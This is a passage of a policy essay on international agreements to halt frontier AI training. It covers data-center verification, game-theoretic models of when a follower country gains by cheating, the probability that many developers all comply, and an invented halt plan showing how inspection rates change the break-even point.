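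*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check known data centers. They would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none left. The operator would record what each chip did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Most of the methods need years of development, although physical inspections can often replace the missing technology. All of this still requires "some participation from monitored countries".

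*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that no country can switch off another's chips and that penalties are minor, so countries obey mainly to protect their reputations. It recommends a five-year agreement that a country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Builders have completed a frontier data center in about four months, so longer notice might let a country outside the agreement overtake its members. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to do that willingly, so the treaty allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

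The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does not assume any goodwill. Each country joins an agreement only if it benefits, and obeys only if it would not gain by cheating.

| Proposal | What others would check | What depends on willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Declared chips and medium-sized training runs | Accepting challenge inspections, reporting secret research, disarming before withdrawal |
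| Scher and Thiergart's survey | What known data centers do with their chips | Giving inspectors access |
| Finke's agreement | The size of training runs | Obeying for the sake of reputation |
| Gan's model | Secret research by either side | Joining and paying for the monitoring |

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan imagines a leading country that is six months ahead of a follower. If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because it has been learning from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the follower's own research adds *a* units of capability a month, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. At constant research speed, it catches up after

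T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. If copying at first contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, this is roughly twice the original lag. Gan's main example, in which research also accelerates, uses a catch-up time of 12 months.

If both countries agree to pause and the follower later cheats, the gap in capability is the same however late the cheating starts. But both countries have continued to install chips, which they may use to serve customers and study safety, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power for its secret research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of the follower's own research every year. Copying does not speed up, so the time it needs to catch up falls by less than half in the first year.

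| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Is the agreement worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The third column depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both obey, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, its rival resumes work and the race begins. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. After month 18.9, inspections cost each country more than it gains by avoiding a race, so the agreement can collapse even if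 everyone has obeyed it.

The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it means the countries would never sign. If a country needs two months to restart its own research after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up 4.4 months after the start, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. Gan says the payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the direction of the change is much more credible than the date. A treaty could also slow the process, for instance by limiting chip production, as Scher and colleagues' draft allows.

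Deterring a country is also different from stopping it. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of success. Reducing its chance of success to 5% in the first month would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Under Gan's assumptions, this would lower each country's payoff by 6.7 points to protect a gain of 1.5. So although the model doesn't assume goodwill, it still contains a compliance forecast, because the payoffs are guesses about what governments want. If a government wanted a successful breakout more than Gan assumes, it would probably try and probably succeed.

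### One defector among twenty

If each of *n* parties obeys with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is p^n.

| Chance that each party obeys | All of 5 obey | All of 10 obey | All of 20 obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

With 20 parties, lowering each one's forecast chance of complying from 99% to 95% cuts the chance that all of them comply by more than half. Experts have often misjudged behaviour by much more than four percentage points. A 90% chance that all 20 comply requires each to be about 99.5% likely to comply, and no forecast in this field is accurate enough to distinguish 99.5% from 97%.

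A ban is more likely to be broken the longer it lasts, just as it is when it covers more parties. If each of 20 developers has a 1% chance of breaking a ban in any year, the chance that nobody breaks it is 82% over one year but only 13% over ten.

The same errors hardly matter for a rule whose benefit is proportional to average compliance. Suppose an age limit on companion chatbots prevents harm to every child who obeys it. If 90% obey instead of the forecast 95%, the limit still delivers about 95% of the expected benefit. By contrast, the same five-point error lowers a ban's chance of success from 36% to 12% if one defector can defeat it.

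The chance that everyone obeys also depends on how the parties' decisions are related. Suppose each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of obeying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all obey is 36%. If they always make the same choice, it is 95%. But suppose developers gain most from cheating when the other 19 obey, so that exactly one always cheats, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each developer still has a 95% chance of obeying, but the chance that all obey is zero. So even with a perfect forecast for each developer, the chance that all obey could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

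A less extreme case is a shared shock, such as a rumour that a rival has resumed training. Suppose each developer is 99% reliable without a shock and 59% reliable after one, and the chance of a shock is 10%. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that everyone obeys rises to 74%. Failures would be larger, because about eight developers would cheat at once after a shock. A forecaster should therefore ask what could make several parties defect together, as well as how likely each is to defect.

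The relationship between the parties' decisions matters less when each party is more reliable. If each of 20 parties has a 99% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is between 80% and 99%, however their decisions are related. Inspections can have the same effect without making developers more honest. If a developer has a 5% chance of cheating and inspectors stop four out of five attempts, it has only a 1% chance of completing a forbidden run. With 20 independent developers, this raises the chance that nobody completes one from 36% to 82%.

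### An invented plan

Suppose several governments are considering a two-year halt to large training runs by 20 developers. The plan fails if any developer secretly completes a forbidden run. All the plan's numbers are assumptions chosen to show the method.

The governments should first work out how much compliance they need. Say they value a successful halt at 100 points. They think a halt that somebody secretly breaks would be 150 points worse than no halt, because cautious developers would have fallen behind a reckless one. The halt is then worth trying if its chance of success, *P*, satisfies

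100 × P > 150 × (1 − P)

which means a chance above 60%. If nobody checks and the developers decide independently, each has to be at least 97.5% likely to obey, because 0.975^20 is about 60%. This is the break-even compliance level. If inspectors would stop four in five attempts, the level falls to about 87%. Officials can calculate both figures before they ask anyone for a forecast, and an expert who knows them can concentrate on whether compliance will be above or below the level that matters.

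The officials then need a base rate, which can vary widely with the cases they choose, as Finke's review of earlier treaties shows. Of about 190 countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, only North Korea has withdrawn. But most members probably never tried to build a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a country that wants one would behave. Both members of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were able to build what it restricted, and the United States withdrew after 30 years. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had submitted plans due in February. Frontier developers, like the members of the missile treaty, are able to do what the rule forbids. In this example, the officials settle on a base rate of 90% over two years.

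Next, the governments ask 20 people for forecasts. The forecasters write down their answers before discussing them, so that nobody copies a confident colleague. Their average is 94%. Nobody has a record of similar bans that could help the officials decide whether to give more weight to the base rate or the panel, so they take the midpoint, 92%.

Most of the panel gave answers between 90% and 97%, but that range reflects only how much the forecasters disagree and leaves out any mistake they share. The officials therefore widen it to 80–98%, extending it further downwards because compliance cannot exceed 100%. They then calculate the chance that nobody completes a forbidden run.

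| Chance that each developer obeys | No inspections | Inspectors stop 80% of attempts | Inspectors stop 90% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (high end) | 67% | 92% | 96% |
| 92% (best estimate) | 19% | 72% | 85% |
| 80% (low end) | 1% | 44% | 67% |

Without inspections, the halt is worth trying only at the high end of the range. With inspectors who stop 80% of attempts, its chance of success exceeds the break-even level of 60% at the best estimate, but not at the low end. If inspectors stop 90%, the halt is worth trying across the whole range, so the governments no longer need to know whether compliance will be 80% or 98%. This holds even if the developers' decisions are not independent. At the low end, each of the 20 developers has a 2% chance of completing a forbidden run, so the chance that at least one does is at most 40%, and the chance of success is at least 60%.

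If inspectors can't stop 90% of attempts, the governments could raise the limit on training until only eight developers could exceed it, though this would mean accepting somewhat more capable models. At the low end, the halt would then have a 72% chance of success if inspectors stopped 80% of attempts.

The plan now depends mostly on the inspectors' success rate, which the governments can measure. They could pay a team to hide imitation training runs and count how many the inspectors find. Ten tests would be too few, because inspectors who find 80% of runs on average would have a 38% chance of finding at least nine. With 50 tests, they would have about a 5% chance of finding at least 45. The team would have to hide the runs as skilfully as a real cheater would, or the results would overstate the success rate.

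The governments should also decide beforehand how they will respond to each measurement. If inspectors find fewer than 45 of the 50 imitation runs, for example, the governments could require more inspections or raise the training limit. If an operator's unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run, they could make the operator switch the chips off, as Scher and colleagues' draft requires when inspectors cannot rule out forbidden work. The deadline for finding a breach should become shorter as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, an inspection system that finds breaches within ten months would be fast enough at the start of a pause but too slow a year later.

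Triggers work only if nobody can easily cancel them. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either country was cheating, it could end the change by withholding its approval.

### The cost of each mistake

The governments might start a halt that developers do not obey, or drop one that developers would have obeyed. In the invented plan without inspections, starting a halt loses about 147 points on average if compliance is only 80%, while dropping it gives up only about 17 if compliance would have been 98%. A government that can't tell which compliance rate to expect therefore has good reason to refuse to start the halt.

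If inspectors stop 90% of attempts to break the halt, it is worth about 17 points even if compliance is 80%, and about 90 if compliance is 98%, before subtracting the cost of the inspections. Dropping the halt because an expert predicts widespread cheating would then be a mistake even if the expert were right. Critics who say that some companies will cheat therefore also need to estimate how many attempts would succeed, and supporters who expect good compliance need to explain what happens if they are wrong.

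Governments can also reduce both risks by starting with a small step. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path that begins with declarations and shared information, and adds inspections and a ban later. If a country hid a data center at the first stage, the others might find out before they had stopped any of their own training. But they warn that a gradual start gives countries more time to hide chips. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", which means preparing the ability to restrain AI before governments know whether they will need it. A later halt would then depend less on forecasts, and governments would lose little if they never used that ability.

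A fixed end date has a similar trade-off. Finke's five-year term would limit the damage if compliance turns out to be poor, because the members have to decide whether to renew the agreement. But developers who expect it to end could spend the fifth year preparing to race. The draft treaty has no end date, which avoids that problem but makes a bad forecast harder to correct.

### Inspectors need consent too

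One objection is that inspectors can work only where governments let them. A planner who doubts that China or the United States would obey a halt has little reason to assume that the same country would let inspectors into its data centers. On this view, planners who rely on verification still have to predict compliance, but with inspections instead of the halt.

Much of the proposed technology depends on consent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a workable scheme in which countries would install special hardware in their data centers and build another data center that all sides trust. Low-tech methods need even more cooperation. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code.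 This would avoid years of waiting for better technology, but few governments have let a rival look so closely at their most valuable companies.

Gan's model probably makes consent look too easy, because it includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the danger that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

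Governments can make some checks without permission. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with about 10,000, but they are unsure about ones with 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more cautious and concludes that nobody can completely rule out a hidden facility of even 100,000. It traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and suggests that roughly a million would remain unexplained after further work. Training on a few thousand H100s could reach the American bill's limit within months, and training on a few hundred could reach the draft treaty's. Spying from outside could therefore help enforce a high limit on training but not a low one.

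The better reply to the objection is that other countries can see a refusal. If a country won't admit inspectors, the others know before they stop their own training, and they can continue it or offer better terms. But if they rely on its promise to comply, they may not discover a breach until it has caught up with them. Governments still have to predict whether a rival will consent to inspections, but they can make their own halt conditional on its answer, which they can't do with a secret breach.

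A country might also withdraw its consent during a pause by expelling the inspectors or vetoing a challenge inspection. It might do so because it is cheating or because it suspects the inspectors of spying, and the other countries would have to decide whether to resume training before they could find out which. In Gan's example, a follower that expelled the inspectors and began racing after two years would catch up in less than six months, so the decision could not wait for a long investigation.
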